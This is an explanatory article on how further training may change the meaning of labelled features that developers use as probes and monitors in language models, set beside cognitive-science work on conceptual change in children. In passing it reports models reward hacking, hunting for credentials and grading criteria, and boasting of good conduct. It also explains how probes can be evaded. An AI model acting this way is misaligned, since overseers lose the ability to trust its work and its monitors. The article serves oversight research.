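# How to detect when further training changes what a model's internal concepts mean

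## What is a labelled feature, and how is it used to watch a model?

A labelled feature is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that people have named, such as "deception" or "harmful request". Developers use these labels to monitor the model. For example, an alarm goes off when the "harmful request" pattern is strong. Developers also keep training the model after naming the patterns. This changes the network's weights but not the labels, so the pattern labelled "deception" may remain but come to represent something else. Cognitive scientists have long studied similar changes in human concepts, which can split in two, merge with others or come to be defined on a different basis. The question is newer for language models, and it depends on what these patterns are and how people name them.

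### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that Chopra (2026) studied in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, has 26 layers, and each activation is 1,152 numbers long. Directions are easier to interpret than individual units in the network, because the same unit often becomes active in unrelated contexts. A direction is a vector $v$ of length one, and the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along it. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that the model uses to represent something. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have numbers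 by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. Measuring one feature would then also pick up a little of its neighbours.

The simplest tool for reading a feature is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ a learned offset and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To get $w$ and $b$, researchers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to tell the two classes apart. They then choose a threshold, and the probe flags whatever scores above it. The amounts of data can be modest. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained each probe on at most 1,000 prompts, less a test set, and took only the activation at the prompt's last token.

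Another method takes even less work because it skips the fitting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a probe for awareness of being tested. Anthropic made one of the probe's three component vectors from a single pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing a test and the other describing it as having a conversation. The vector is the difference between the two sentences' last-token activations.

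A probe needs somebody to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry, called a latent, has its own direction. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder adds the active ones back together:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

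ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The dictionaries Chopra used have JumpReLU, a variant that also zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A common training objective is to minimise $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. A dictionary has many more latents than an activation has numbers. Gemma's activations have 1,152 numbers, and Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents.

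A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three numbers and the dictionary four latents, with directions

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$
- $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$
- $d_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6)$
- $d_4 = (-0.6, 0, -0.8)$

If the encoder uses the same four directions, with every offset at zero, the activation $x = (2, 3, 4)$ gives the dot products 2, 5, 0 and −4.4. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, which leaves $z = (2, 5, 0, 0)$. The decoder then gives $2d_1 + 5d_2 = (2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (2, 3, 4)$, so two latents are enough to reconstruct the original activation exactly. Real dictionaries leave some error. If somebody had labelled the first latent "legal text" and the second "asking for permission", we would read the activation as a little "legal text" and a lot of "asking for permission". Swapping the two labels would change that reading but none of the numbers.

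A latent is only the tool's estimate of a feature. The dictionary may split one feature across several latents, combine two features in one latent, or miss a feature entirely.

### Where the label comes from

To build a probe, someone first labels a set of texts for a property, and the probe takes that property's name. A model often does the labelling. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), one language model cut long conversations into chunks, and a judge model took each chunk through a fixed graph of questions about the developer's cyber policy. When the judge was unsure, it could follow both branches, and a chunk received a label only if all the branches ended in the same verdict. This process produced more than a million labelled chunks. For this probe, "harmful" means harmful under that policy as the judge model applied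 it.

A probe's name can also describe its training data imprecisely. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe learned from the contrast between two kinds of request, safe prompts that only look unsafe and prompts that are unsafe. A reader who knew only the name would probably expect the probe to detect what the model is about to do.

Training an SAE produces thousands of numbered latents, which somebody must then label. Usually, they collect the passages on which a latent is most active and write a short description of what those passages have in common. A language model can write the descriptions. Chopra took existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public collection, and had another model sort them into seven groups such as "code", "reasoning" and "safety". Developers may instead start with a concept and look for latents that match it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes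 an automated pipeline that builds pairs of texts with and without a concept and picks out the latents that respond to the difference. Researchers can also start from an incident. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding a transcript in which a model behaved badly, looking up which latents were active in it, and reusing those as probes on other transcripts. Many of these latents turn out to be "boring", tied to syntax or to particular words.

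None of these procedures guarantees an accurate label. A description based on the top examples, where a latent is most active, may not fit its weaker activations. Labels also don't usually distinguish between doing something and reading about it. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it had to discard whole clusters of alarms in which a feature for some bad behaviour had fired because the model was reading about that behaviour or writing fiction with a character who behaved that way. In the Mythos 5 work, a "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged an episode of reward hacking, in which the model copied a reference solution it had found in the project's history. The model's state may have had something to do with boredom, or the probe may have detected something correlated with it.

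Different ways of measuring the same labelled concept can also disagree. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated in three ways: with probes, with a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and with follow-up questions put to the model. The three measures correlated only weakly, and Anthropic left open whether the concept has several sides or the measurements are noisy. SAEs gave no measurement of a related concept, the model's awareness that a grader will score its work, because either the dictionary lacked the right latents or the procedure for naming latents missed them. These problems arose before anyone asked whether further training had changed the concepts.

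### Three senses of a feature's meaning

Part of the trouble is that "what the feature means" can refer to three things. The first is the feature's firing set, which is the set of inputs on which it is active. Nearly every label describes this. The second is the feature's effect on later layers and on the text the model produces. The third is its place among the other features, meaning which directions lie close to it, which features tend to be active alongside it, and which ones feed into it.

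One experiment on Mythos Preview involves all three. The model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched for them in the memory of a running process. A feature that Anthropic had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during the search, and most active when the model proposed tools for dumping the raw memory, which fits the label. The researchers then artificially added the feature's direction to the activations. A moderate amount made the model stop, call the task unsafe and decline, although the label suggests that it should have increased risky behaviour. Subtracting the direction also ended the credential search, but the model then approached the task by ordinary means and never took up the idea. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the content of the transgression and a negative connotation, and that the connotation dominates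 at high strength. As evidence, it cites the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature, which are all unpleasant and agitated, headed by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity is slight, though, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three, where 1 means the same direction.

These aspects can change separately when training continues. Anthropic tried to explain how Mythos Preview's behaviour had changed over post-training by looking at which features had become more or less active. It had little success, partly because the causal effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training". Anthropic mentions this only in passing and gives no count, and some of the change may come from using one dictionary on several versions of a model. Still, the observation comes from a developer's own work on a frontier model, and it concerns causal effects, which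 labels leave out.

### What happens to the model afterwards

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects prompts $x_i$ with good responses $y_i$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those responses more probable, which means minimising $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a test or a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For recent models, this last stage includes long sessions of coding and computer use.

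Models continue to change after release. Operators compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, or customise it with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one purpose. Duan tested probes against both kinds of update. Changes are larger when a supplier replaces the model with a new version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, consider a deployer who sets a probe's threshold once, so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then receives a new model on someone else's schedule. The probe and its threshold are left unchanged, or "frozen", and can fail even when the new model still contains the information the probe reads.

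A label describes a feature in one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in training, and that is often not the copy people end up using. Anthropic trained its dictionary for Mythos Preview on one snapshot from post-training and carried out its analyses on various early versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that every activation in its section on model internals comes from an early snapshot, although most of the behavioural tests ran on the final one. Developers want to find problems while there is still time to fix them, and training a new dictionary for every checkpoint would be expensive. But applying these analyses to the released model assumes that what was found in the earlier one still holds.

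### Four uses in oversight

The simplest use of a labelled feature is as an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Google's model. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of serving the first, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. The best arrangement relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent on, the error rate was lower than that of either method by itself, though the error bars are wide. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned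 them, which shows that a probe's label can be unreliable even when the model has not changed.

Alfano and colleagues built a more elaborate alarm for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The alarm is a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation and gives a new score at every token. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the calibration data, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. They trained the probe only on activations from one frozen copy of Beam, so the 93.1% figure applies to that copy.

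A dashboard tracks labelled features over time. During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of each watched feature, and flagged transcripts that scored in the top 1% of a reference set. A model then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the worst ones. One was flagged because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for its task's grading criteria. By June 2026, Anthropic had switched to trained probes, which it ran on every transcript for most of Mythos 5's post-training.

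People use dashboards to compare early training with late training, or one model with the next, and these comparisons depend on the assumption that a feature's meaning stays constant. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such comparison. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed test transcripts, and a judge scored how far an internal sense of being tested had shaped what the model did. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic published little on how this awareness alters behaviour. A more basic problem is that we can't tell from the percentages alone why the share rose to 43%. The model may more often act on the suspicion that it is being tested, or the internal readouts may have come to respond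 to more things.

In the third use, steering, researchers change the activations by adding a multiple of a feature's direction, $x' = x + \alpha v$, with negative $\alpha$ to suppress the feature. In ablation, they remove the feature's component entirely, $x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$. When Anthropic steered a version of Mythos 5 away from awareness of its grader, certain habits became rarer, including advertising its own good conduct and declaring that it had followed instructions. Its reward in training also fell, which suggests that these habits had been increasing its reward. Anthropic also steers against awareness of being tested and repeats its alignment evaluations, to see whether good behaviour persists when the model is less inclined to suspect a test. This check relies on the direction's causal effect. If the direction no longer affected the model's suspicion, behaviour would stay good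 because the steering had done nothing, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

Finally, a developer could make a probe's score part of the reward, so that training itself pushes the "deception" score down. Alfano and colleagues mention training on probe scores as future work. Anthropic stated for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that it had never used such scores as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed. Training on the score is risky because it equally rewards a model for deceiving less and for representing deception along a direction that the probe does not measure. Manual fixes apply some of the same pressure, since a developer who adjusts the training until the monitoring stops flagging problems is also selecting for models that the probes don't flag. But a few fixes apply much less pressure than a reward at every step.

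## How do cognitive scientists tell a changed concept from a changed belief?

Many preschool children say that cars are alive. They may have the adult concept of life and be wrong about cars. Developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues instead, in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000), that the children's belief is true but is about something other than what adults call life.

### Core properties and theories

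On Carey's account, a concept is a unit of thought roughly equivalent to a single word, and it includes many properties of the things it applies to. Properties that explain others are closer to the concept's core, and the properties they explain are more peripheral. For example, inheritance is closer to the core than children's resemblance to their parents, because inheritance explains the resemblance. What counts as core therefore depends on the explanations a person has. Carey calls a body of such explanations a theory, whether it belongs to a physicist or a four-year-old. Adults understand a baby as an animal's offspring, which explains why it is small and helpless, whereas preschoolers think being small and helpless is what makes something a baby.

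Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a parent who doubted this and questioned her four-year-old son. He agreed that pigeons, dogs, cows and cats have babies. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have "short worms". He explained that babies are small creatures that need bigger ones to look after them, and he seems to have thought that worms do too little for a small one to need help. He allowed that people could call short worms babies, but said that they might then as well talk about baby rocks. Carey accepts that the story alone would also fit a child with the adult concept and some odd beliefs.

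When Carey asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they offered George Washington, "my grandfather", monsters, fairies and pictures, but not tables or chairs. For them, "not alive" seems to cover whatever is dead, imaginary, absent or only a likeness, and a car is none of these. Carey's three-year-old daughter found it funny that statues aren't alive but you can still see them, since her grandfather was dead and she couldn't see him. Adults aren't puzzled by this because they distinguish things that have died from the kinds of things that never lived.

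### Differentiation, coalescence and reanalysis

Carey takes three kinds of conceptual change from the history of science. In differentiation, two or more concepts replace one. Galileo divided a general concept of speed into average velocity over a whole journey and instantaneous velocity at a single moment. In coalescence, one concept replaces two that people had treated as different in kind. Aristotle's physics separated natural motion, such as the fall of a stone, from violent motion, such as the flight of a thrown stone, and Galileo merged them into one concept. In reanalysis, a concept's basic structure changes. Before Newton, weight was a simple property of an object. Newton made it a relation between objects, so that a stone's weight depends on the body attracting it as well as on the stone, although people still called the same stones heavy.

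Carey finds all three in children's biology. The preschooler's concept of "not alive" splits into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Preschoolers see animals and plants as so different that asking whether a plant eats makes no sense to them, but they later merge the two into a single category of living things. Children also reanalyse death, which they first understand as a kind of motionlessness and later as the breakdown of the body's workings. Carey first dated these changes to ages four to ten, though later research suggests that children acquire much of the new biology by seven or eight.

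In the cases of differentiation that interest Carey, the old undivided concept has no place in the later way of thinking, even as a general heading. Learning subcategories is not enough. A two-year-old may not distinguish collies from poodles, but will still have the concept "dog" after learning to do so, because a collie is still a dog and the word is used as before.

Heat and temperature are the standard example. Amounts of heat add up, so two cups of hot water contain twice as much heat as one. Temperatures don't add up in this way, so mixing a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F gives two cups at 90°F, not 180°F. Modern physics has no broader quantity that includes both heat and temperature. Yet Wiser and Carey (1983) found that the seventeenth-century Academy of Florence, whose members were the first to investigate heat systematically, used a single concept, "degree of heat". To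 a modern reader, it looks like temperature in some passages and amount of heat in others.

The ambiguity alone would not prove that the Florentines had a single concept, because they might have lacked one of the two modern concepts, or had both and believed that heat and temperature always rise together. Wiser and Carey decided between these possibilities by examining the concept's role in the Florentines' theory. The Florentines never measured heat and temperature separately and never asked how the two were related. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black used heat to explain some phenomena and temperature to explain others, and had laws connecting the two. No theory since Black's has used the Florentine concept.

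### Size, weight and density

Children write no treatises to analyse, so experimenters have to set tasks to find out how they use a concept. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested 78 children aged three to nine from schools and nurseries in Cambridge and Brookline, Massachusetts. The tasks required no measurement or units, and density meant only how heavy an object was for its size.

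The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had described young children as fusing size and weight into one notion of quantity. To test this, Smith and colleagues used cubes of different materials. Children predicted which cubes would fit into a box and, in another task, which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse. Half the cubes were either small and heavy, like the steel one, or large and light, like the styrofoam one. A child with a single size/weight concept should make more mistakes on these cubes, because their size and weight conflict. The children also held pairs of cylinders and judged in one task whether one was larger, and in another whether one was heavier.

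The predicted errors did not appear. With the box, the children made 11 errors in 624 answers. The bridge was harder, but they made errors less often on the critical cubes (10%) than on the others (14%). When the children compared the weights of cylinders, 89% of their errors were calling two different weights the same, which suggests that they could not judge weight well by hand. Smith and colleagues concluded that even three-year-olds have separate concepts of size and weight.

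The results for density were different. In the main task, children practised sorting pieces of metal into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family", then sorted ten new blocks hidden under yellow paper. The two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, and the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300. A child who put every block above a certain weight into the steel family would misplace at least two of these four. In a second task, the child held a small steel block and a larger, heavier aluminium one and said which was steel. In a third, the child looked at and held two uncovered cylinders and said whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

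The four critical blocks accounted for 85% of the errors in the sorting task. Some children sorted by a single weight cut-off, others sorted correctly, and many did something in between. These children put a small steel block with the steel, although it was lighter than blocks they had called aluminium, but then misplaced another block because they judged it by weight.

The order of the blocks suggests that these mixed answers weren't just careless mistakes. When children in this group sorted a critical block correctly, they had last handled a similar-sized block of the other metal an average of 1.8 blocks earlier, compared with 3.1 when they sorted one incorrectly. For children who went by weight alone, the two averages were nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. So the mixed group did sometimes judge how heavy a block was for its size, especially when a recent block made the comparison easy.

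Smith and colleagues then classified each child by their answers to all three density tasks. The results below are numbers of children, converted from percentages.

| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

They describe a progression in which children have no concept of density at ages three and four, a single undivided concept of weight and density from five to seven, and a separate concept of density by eight or nine. The data fit this progression imperfectly, since half of the youngest children already gave mixed answers. They inferred the progression by comparing children of different ages, not by following the same children as they grew.

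Smith and colleagues require more than mixed answers before concluding that a child has a single concept combining "heavy" and "heavy for its size". The child must never systematically apply one component in some situations and the other in different situations. In some situations, the child must apply both to the same thing, unsystematically. The child must also have no generalisations specific to either component and no beliefs about how the two are related. A child who simply lacked the concept of density would never adjust for size.

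Smith and colleagues also looked for confusion in the other direction. Eleven children showed signs of letting density affect their judgments of weight, for instance by calling the smaller, denser cylinder heavier when it was lighter. Eight of them belonged to the mixed group, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. Practice at judging heaviness for size seems to have affected what they meant by "heavier". Adults' use of the word helps explain this. They call a thing heavy for a telephone or heavy for a child to carry, and a young child would take "heavy for its size" as another such comparison.

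Children's confusion of weight and density is well established, but the explanation is less settled. TERC's *Density*, which describes a later school study with three tasks free of formulas and technical vocabulary, reports that children starting third grade still tended to mix up the two. Kloos (2010) notes that adults make the mistake too, and argues that misconceptions arise when constraints immediately present in a task compete. One of the 1985 results would fit this view. Children let weight mislead them almost twice as often when they held two blocks and chose between them as when they sorted the same blocks one at a time. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder reasoning that the choice requires. On either explanation, a researcher who used only one of these tasks would have reached a very different estimate of how many children understood density, depending on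 which task it was.

### Can adults translate what children say?

Carey also makes the stronger claim that the concepts of preschoolers and adults are locally incommensurable. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and means that people cannot translate statements made with one set of concepts into the other. "Locally" limits this to a cluster of terms that people learn together and define through one another, while children and adults share the rest of the language.

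Kuhn's example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things give off. A modern reader can often work out what these chemists were referring to. Their "dephlogisticated air" is oxygen in some passages and air enriched with oxygen in others. But if we replace the term with a different modern phrase each time, the text as a whole no longer makes sense, because its author thought all dephlogisticated substances had something essential in common. A historian can still learn the old vocabulary and teach it to others, which Kuhn and Carey consider interpretation rather than translation. Adults describe children's concepts in the same way.

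Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, thinks that ordinary translation can explain nearly all of the differences between what children and adults say. We can say that the child has our concept "baby" and falsely believes that worms have no babies. We can translate the child's "alive" as "active", and then it is unsurprising that the child calls the sun "alive". We may have to invent a word for the child's "dead", since neither "no longer living" nor "never alive" fits what children say. But needing one new word when the others are shared hardly makes the two systems incommensurable.

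Khalidi also argues that concepts either match or don't. If children and adults only partly share the concept "baby", they only partly disagree about whether worms have babies, and nobody has a logic of partial contradiction. Partial matches would also make it hard to explain how a child gets from one stage to the next.

The proposal is most convincing for "baby". It is weaker for "alive", because preschoolers contrast being alive with being dead, imaginary or only a picture, and "active" captures little of this. Khalidi's concession about "dead" also weakens the proposal for "alive". According to Carey, preschoolers treat "dead" and "not alive" as the same thing, so if one changes meaning, the other does too.

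Carey places conceptual differences on a continuum, with incommensurable systems at the far end. Johnson and Carey, in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, add that there is no sharp line between gaining knowledge and changing concepts, and that conceptual change takes time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a difference must be to count as a new concept. Both sides agree that replacing the child's concept of "dead" with the adult's would misrepresent what the child thinks.

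### What is it that changes?

Another objection is that nobody has explained what a concept is. diSessa and Sherin (*What changes in conceptual change?*, 1998) use Carey's work as their main example, although they consider it among the best in the field. They ask how she knows that "living thing" is a single item in anyone's mind, even an adult's, since a person may sort living from nonliving things without using a single mental structure to do it. They also doubt that "dog", "force" and "number" are enough alike for one theory to cover them all.

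This vagueness makes it unclear what differentiation and coalescence are. If a concept is a set of examples, differentiation means splitting the set and coalescence means joining two sets. If it is a prototype, an idealised typical member, it is hard to see what merging the prototypes of animal and plant would produce. If a concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, coalescence must be some complicated rearrangement of those links. It isn't clear from Carey's statements which of these she means, and diSessa and Sherin conclude that "animal and plant coalesce" is less informative than it seems. They propose replacing the general notion of a concept with several more precise ones. One is the coordination class, a systematic collection of strategies for reading one type of information from the world, such as the force on an object.

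DiSessa and Sherin caution that it is a big step from students' answers to any claim about their mental representations. They illustrate this with an experiment by Trowbridge and McDermott in which two balls roll along parallel tracks and one overtakes the other. When asked whether the balls ever have the same speed, many physics students picked the moments when the balls were side by side. Trowbridge and McDermott inferred that the students had not yet differentiated position from speed.

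The weight study is less exposed to this criticism than the work on biology. Smith and colleagues name the two components and state what would count as evidence that they are not united. They also explain why the components shouldn't themselves be called concepts, which would mean that no concept ever differentiates. They answer, following Kuhn, that two components form one concept as long as they have no separate roles in the person's theory. Applying this answer still requires a way to identify the theory and to decide which parts of it fix a concept's meaning. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, describes the second problem as a continuing challenge for psychologists, who must separate the aspects of a representation that determine its meaning from those that are only beliefs about the thing represented. In a commentary on her work, Keil (2011) observes that everyday concepts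 often have "heavily degraded internal content", which makes it harder to explain how they change.

### Old concepts that stay in use

*Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) collects evidence that an earlier concept often survives after someone learns a later one, although differentiation, coalescence and reanalysis all suggest that the later concept replaces it. In the most systematic experiment it reviews, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked college-educated adults to judge statements as true or false as quickly as possible. The intuitive and scientific views agreed on some statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on others, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth". In all ten fields tested, from astronomy to waves, people were slower and less accurate on the statements where the two views disagreed. Science professors who later took the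 test were more accurate than undergraduates, but no faster.

The same effect appears with density. Adults take longer to predict which of two objects will sink faster when they have to judge by material than when they can judge by size. Some patients with Alzheimer's disease give the childhood answers again, saying that the sun is alive and that plants are not.

Shtulman and Lombrozo call this coexistence, and they favour the explanation that people keep an old theory because it remains useful for quick, everyday inferences. They grant that the evidence from speed and accuracy is indirect. Slow answers could come from a conflict within one theory, or from leftover fragments smaller than a concept. But the results from professors make it hard to argue that people are slow because they never finished learning the science. If the old concepts do persist, the scientific theory an adult has learned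 meets Carey's requirement that the undivided concept play no further role, but the adult may still use that concept.

### Errors, inferences and clusters

A single wrong answer can come from either a false belief or a different concept, so researchers look for patterns of error that only one of these would produce. One method is to change a question's wording in a way that should matter to anyone with the adult concept. Piaget asked children whether a car was alive or not alive. Russell and Dennis (1940), trying to replicate his findings, asked whether it was alive or dead. The second question makes no sense to an adult, because only something that was once alive can be dead. The children's answers were indistinguishable from those Piaget had obtained.

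Researchers can also test what children infer about an unfamiliar property, since the children can't answer by repeating a fact they learned from adults. Carey showed six-year-olds pictures of dogs and flowers and told them that both have golgi. Someone with the concept of a living thing would infer that other animals and plants have golgi and that inanimate objects don't. The six-year-olds sometimes included inanimate objects, as Carey had predicted for children who don't yet have that concept.

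Finally, concepts tend to change in clusters, whereas a person can correct a belief about cars and leave everything else as it was. *Learning Conceptual Change* gives an example from mechanics, in which students who unite free fall and projectile motion in the concept of accelerated motion also come to distinguish accelerated from uniform motion. In the 1985 study, children developed a concept of density alongside new ideas about weight and matter. Smith and colleagues interviewed some of the same children and found that 75% of the four-to-six-year-olds thought a styrofoam ball weighed nothing, usually because they couldn't feel its weight, while 75% of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighed a tiny bit because "everything has to weigh something".

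The children also considered a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size as the experimenter repeatedly cut both in half. Half of the oldest children, but none of the four-year-olds, said that the clay would weigh more however small the pieces became. A child who thinks of weight as something felt in the hand will think a crumb of clay has none, and will find it difficult to think of heaviness for size as a property of the clay itself. The changes did not all happen at the same time in each child, and with only eight children per age group in the clay task, the study can't establish which came first.

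## What would the same kinds of change look like inside a language model?

Psychologists have to infer a child's concepts from what the child says and does. Researchers who study a language model can also read its activations, alter them, and run the same text through two checkpoints, so they can define differentiation, coalescence and reanalysis in measurable terms. The working definitions below extend Carey's terms from people to models. None of the interpretability studies cited with them proposes these definitions.

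### What to measure

Carey holds that a concept's meaning consists of what it refers to and part of the role it has in a person's thinking. A feature in a language model has a rough counterpart of each. The set of inputs it fires on corresponds to what a concept refers to. Its effects on later layers and the output, together with its relations to other features, correspond to the concept's role in thinking.

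To compare two checkpoints, researchers need a fixed collection of texts $D$. If $f_c(x)$ is the strength of the feature on text $x$ at checkpoint $c$, and $k$ is a threshold, the firing set is

$$F_c = \{x \in D : f_c(x) > k\}.$$

The feature's effect on a text is what changes when researchers remove it from the activations. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $\ell_c(x)$ is the full list of logits and $\ell_c^{-f}(x)$ is the same list with the feature removed, the effect is

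$$E_c(x) = \ell_c^{-f}(x) - \ell_c(x).$$

No single formula covers a feature's relations to other features, so researchers would have to list them.

Further training could change which words a latent makes more likely without changing its firing set, so comparing firing sets alone would miss a lot. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe what activates individual latents in the small model Gemma 2 2B, then test each description on prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. The agent also intervened on each latent and described the words that became more likely. In their illustration, a latent fires on words about cats but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among latents with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7%.

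Effects also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many different prompts and found that the logits rarely changed in one consistent direction. The effects were somewhat orderly for latents for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, but scattered for latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as one would expect when that word differs each time. A fair comparison of $E_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{new}}(x)$ therefore uses the same texts for both.

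Researchers must also decide which feature in the new checkpoint to compare with a given feature in the old one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching latents across separately trained dictionaries is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. The definitions therefore apply to the features a model uses rather than to dictionary latents, and a latent that seems to split is only evidence that a feature has split.

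| Change | Firing set | Effects | The old feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational drift | Same | Same | Continues along a different direction or at a different offset |
| Differentiation | Two or more features divide the old set | Differ between the new features | Nothing plays its role |
| Coalescence | One feature covers two old sets | One set of effects replaces two | Neither old feature has a separate role |
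| Reanalysis | Nearly the same on ordinary text, but a different property controls firing | May stay the same or change | Keeps most of its examples |
| Coexistence | A new feature overlaps with the old set | The new feature has its own | Stays in use |

### Drift without a change of meaning

In representational drift, the model keeps the same information but stores it differently. Suppose that training rotates every activation by a matrix $R$ and shifts it by $b$, so that $x' = Rx + b$, and that the later layers adjust to match. A feature that used to lie along $v$ now lies along $Rv$, and

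$$(Rv)\cdot(x' - b) = (Rv)\cdot(Rx) = v \cdot x.$$

For example, the activation $(3, 1)$ has a reading of 3 along the direction $(1, 0)$. A quarter turn moves the activation to $(-1, 3)$ and the direction to $(0, 1)$, and the reading is still 3. The reading along the old direction would be −1.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed a similar process in the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model that writes code. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it. All 169 sets of neurons were still changing after two trillion tokens of training.

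For 16 of these pieces of grammar, Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted the tokens that the grammar requires. These predictions had mostly stopped improving after the first 4% of training. By the end, only 14% of the neurons from that early point were still in the current sets. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the current ones raised the prediction error by an extra 0.40 nats (a unit of error), while removing the early ones raised it by an extra 0.14 nats, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet a linear probe still detected the grammar with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three checkpoints tested.

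Wilam explicitly distinguishes this drift from a change in a concept's meaning. The method would also have had trouble detecting such a change. It selects neurons by their response to a grammatical feature the experimenter has defined, so it tracks that feature to whichever neurons now respond to it.

### Three invented examples

The following examples are invented. In the first, a model has a "deception" feature that fires on lies told by fictional characters and on the assistant's own false statements. In both cases, the feature makes the model more likely to hint that the speaker is hiding something. Developers then train the model to write better stories and to correct its own errors. Afterwards, one feature fires on lies in fiction and makes the model more likely to write that another character will find out. A second fires on the assistant's false statements and makes a correction more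 likely. "Deception" has differentiated, because no feature has the old effect in both settings.

This conclusion holds only if the old feature was undivided. Smith and colleagues likewise required that the two components of children's single concept of weight and density have no separate roles. If later layers had already combined "deception" with a feature for fiction, and so treated fictional lies differently, the model would have had the distinction before the extra training, and the label "deception" would have been too coarse.

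The old concept of deception must also be gone. A probe trained on both kinds of deception might work well even if the old concept is gone, since the sum of the two new directions picks up some of each. The probe's success would only show that both kinds of information are available. The old concept survives if later layers still respond to that sum as they did before.

The second invented example starts with two features, "harmful request" and "request that looks like a test". These can occur separately, since a real user may ask for something harmful and a test may contain only harmless questions. At first, the "harmful request" feature makes a refusal more likely, while the "test" feature makes the model write more carefully. Suppose that in further training almost every harmful request comes from a recognisable test, and almost every test contains a harmful request. A single feature could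 come to fire on either kind of request and produce both effects. If nothing in the model still played the two old roles separately, the features would have coalesced.

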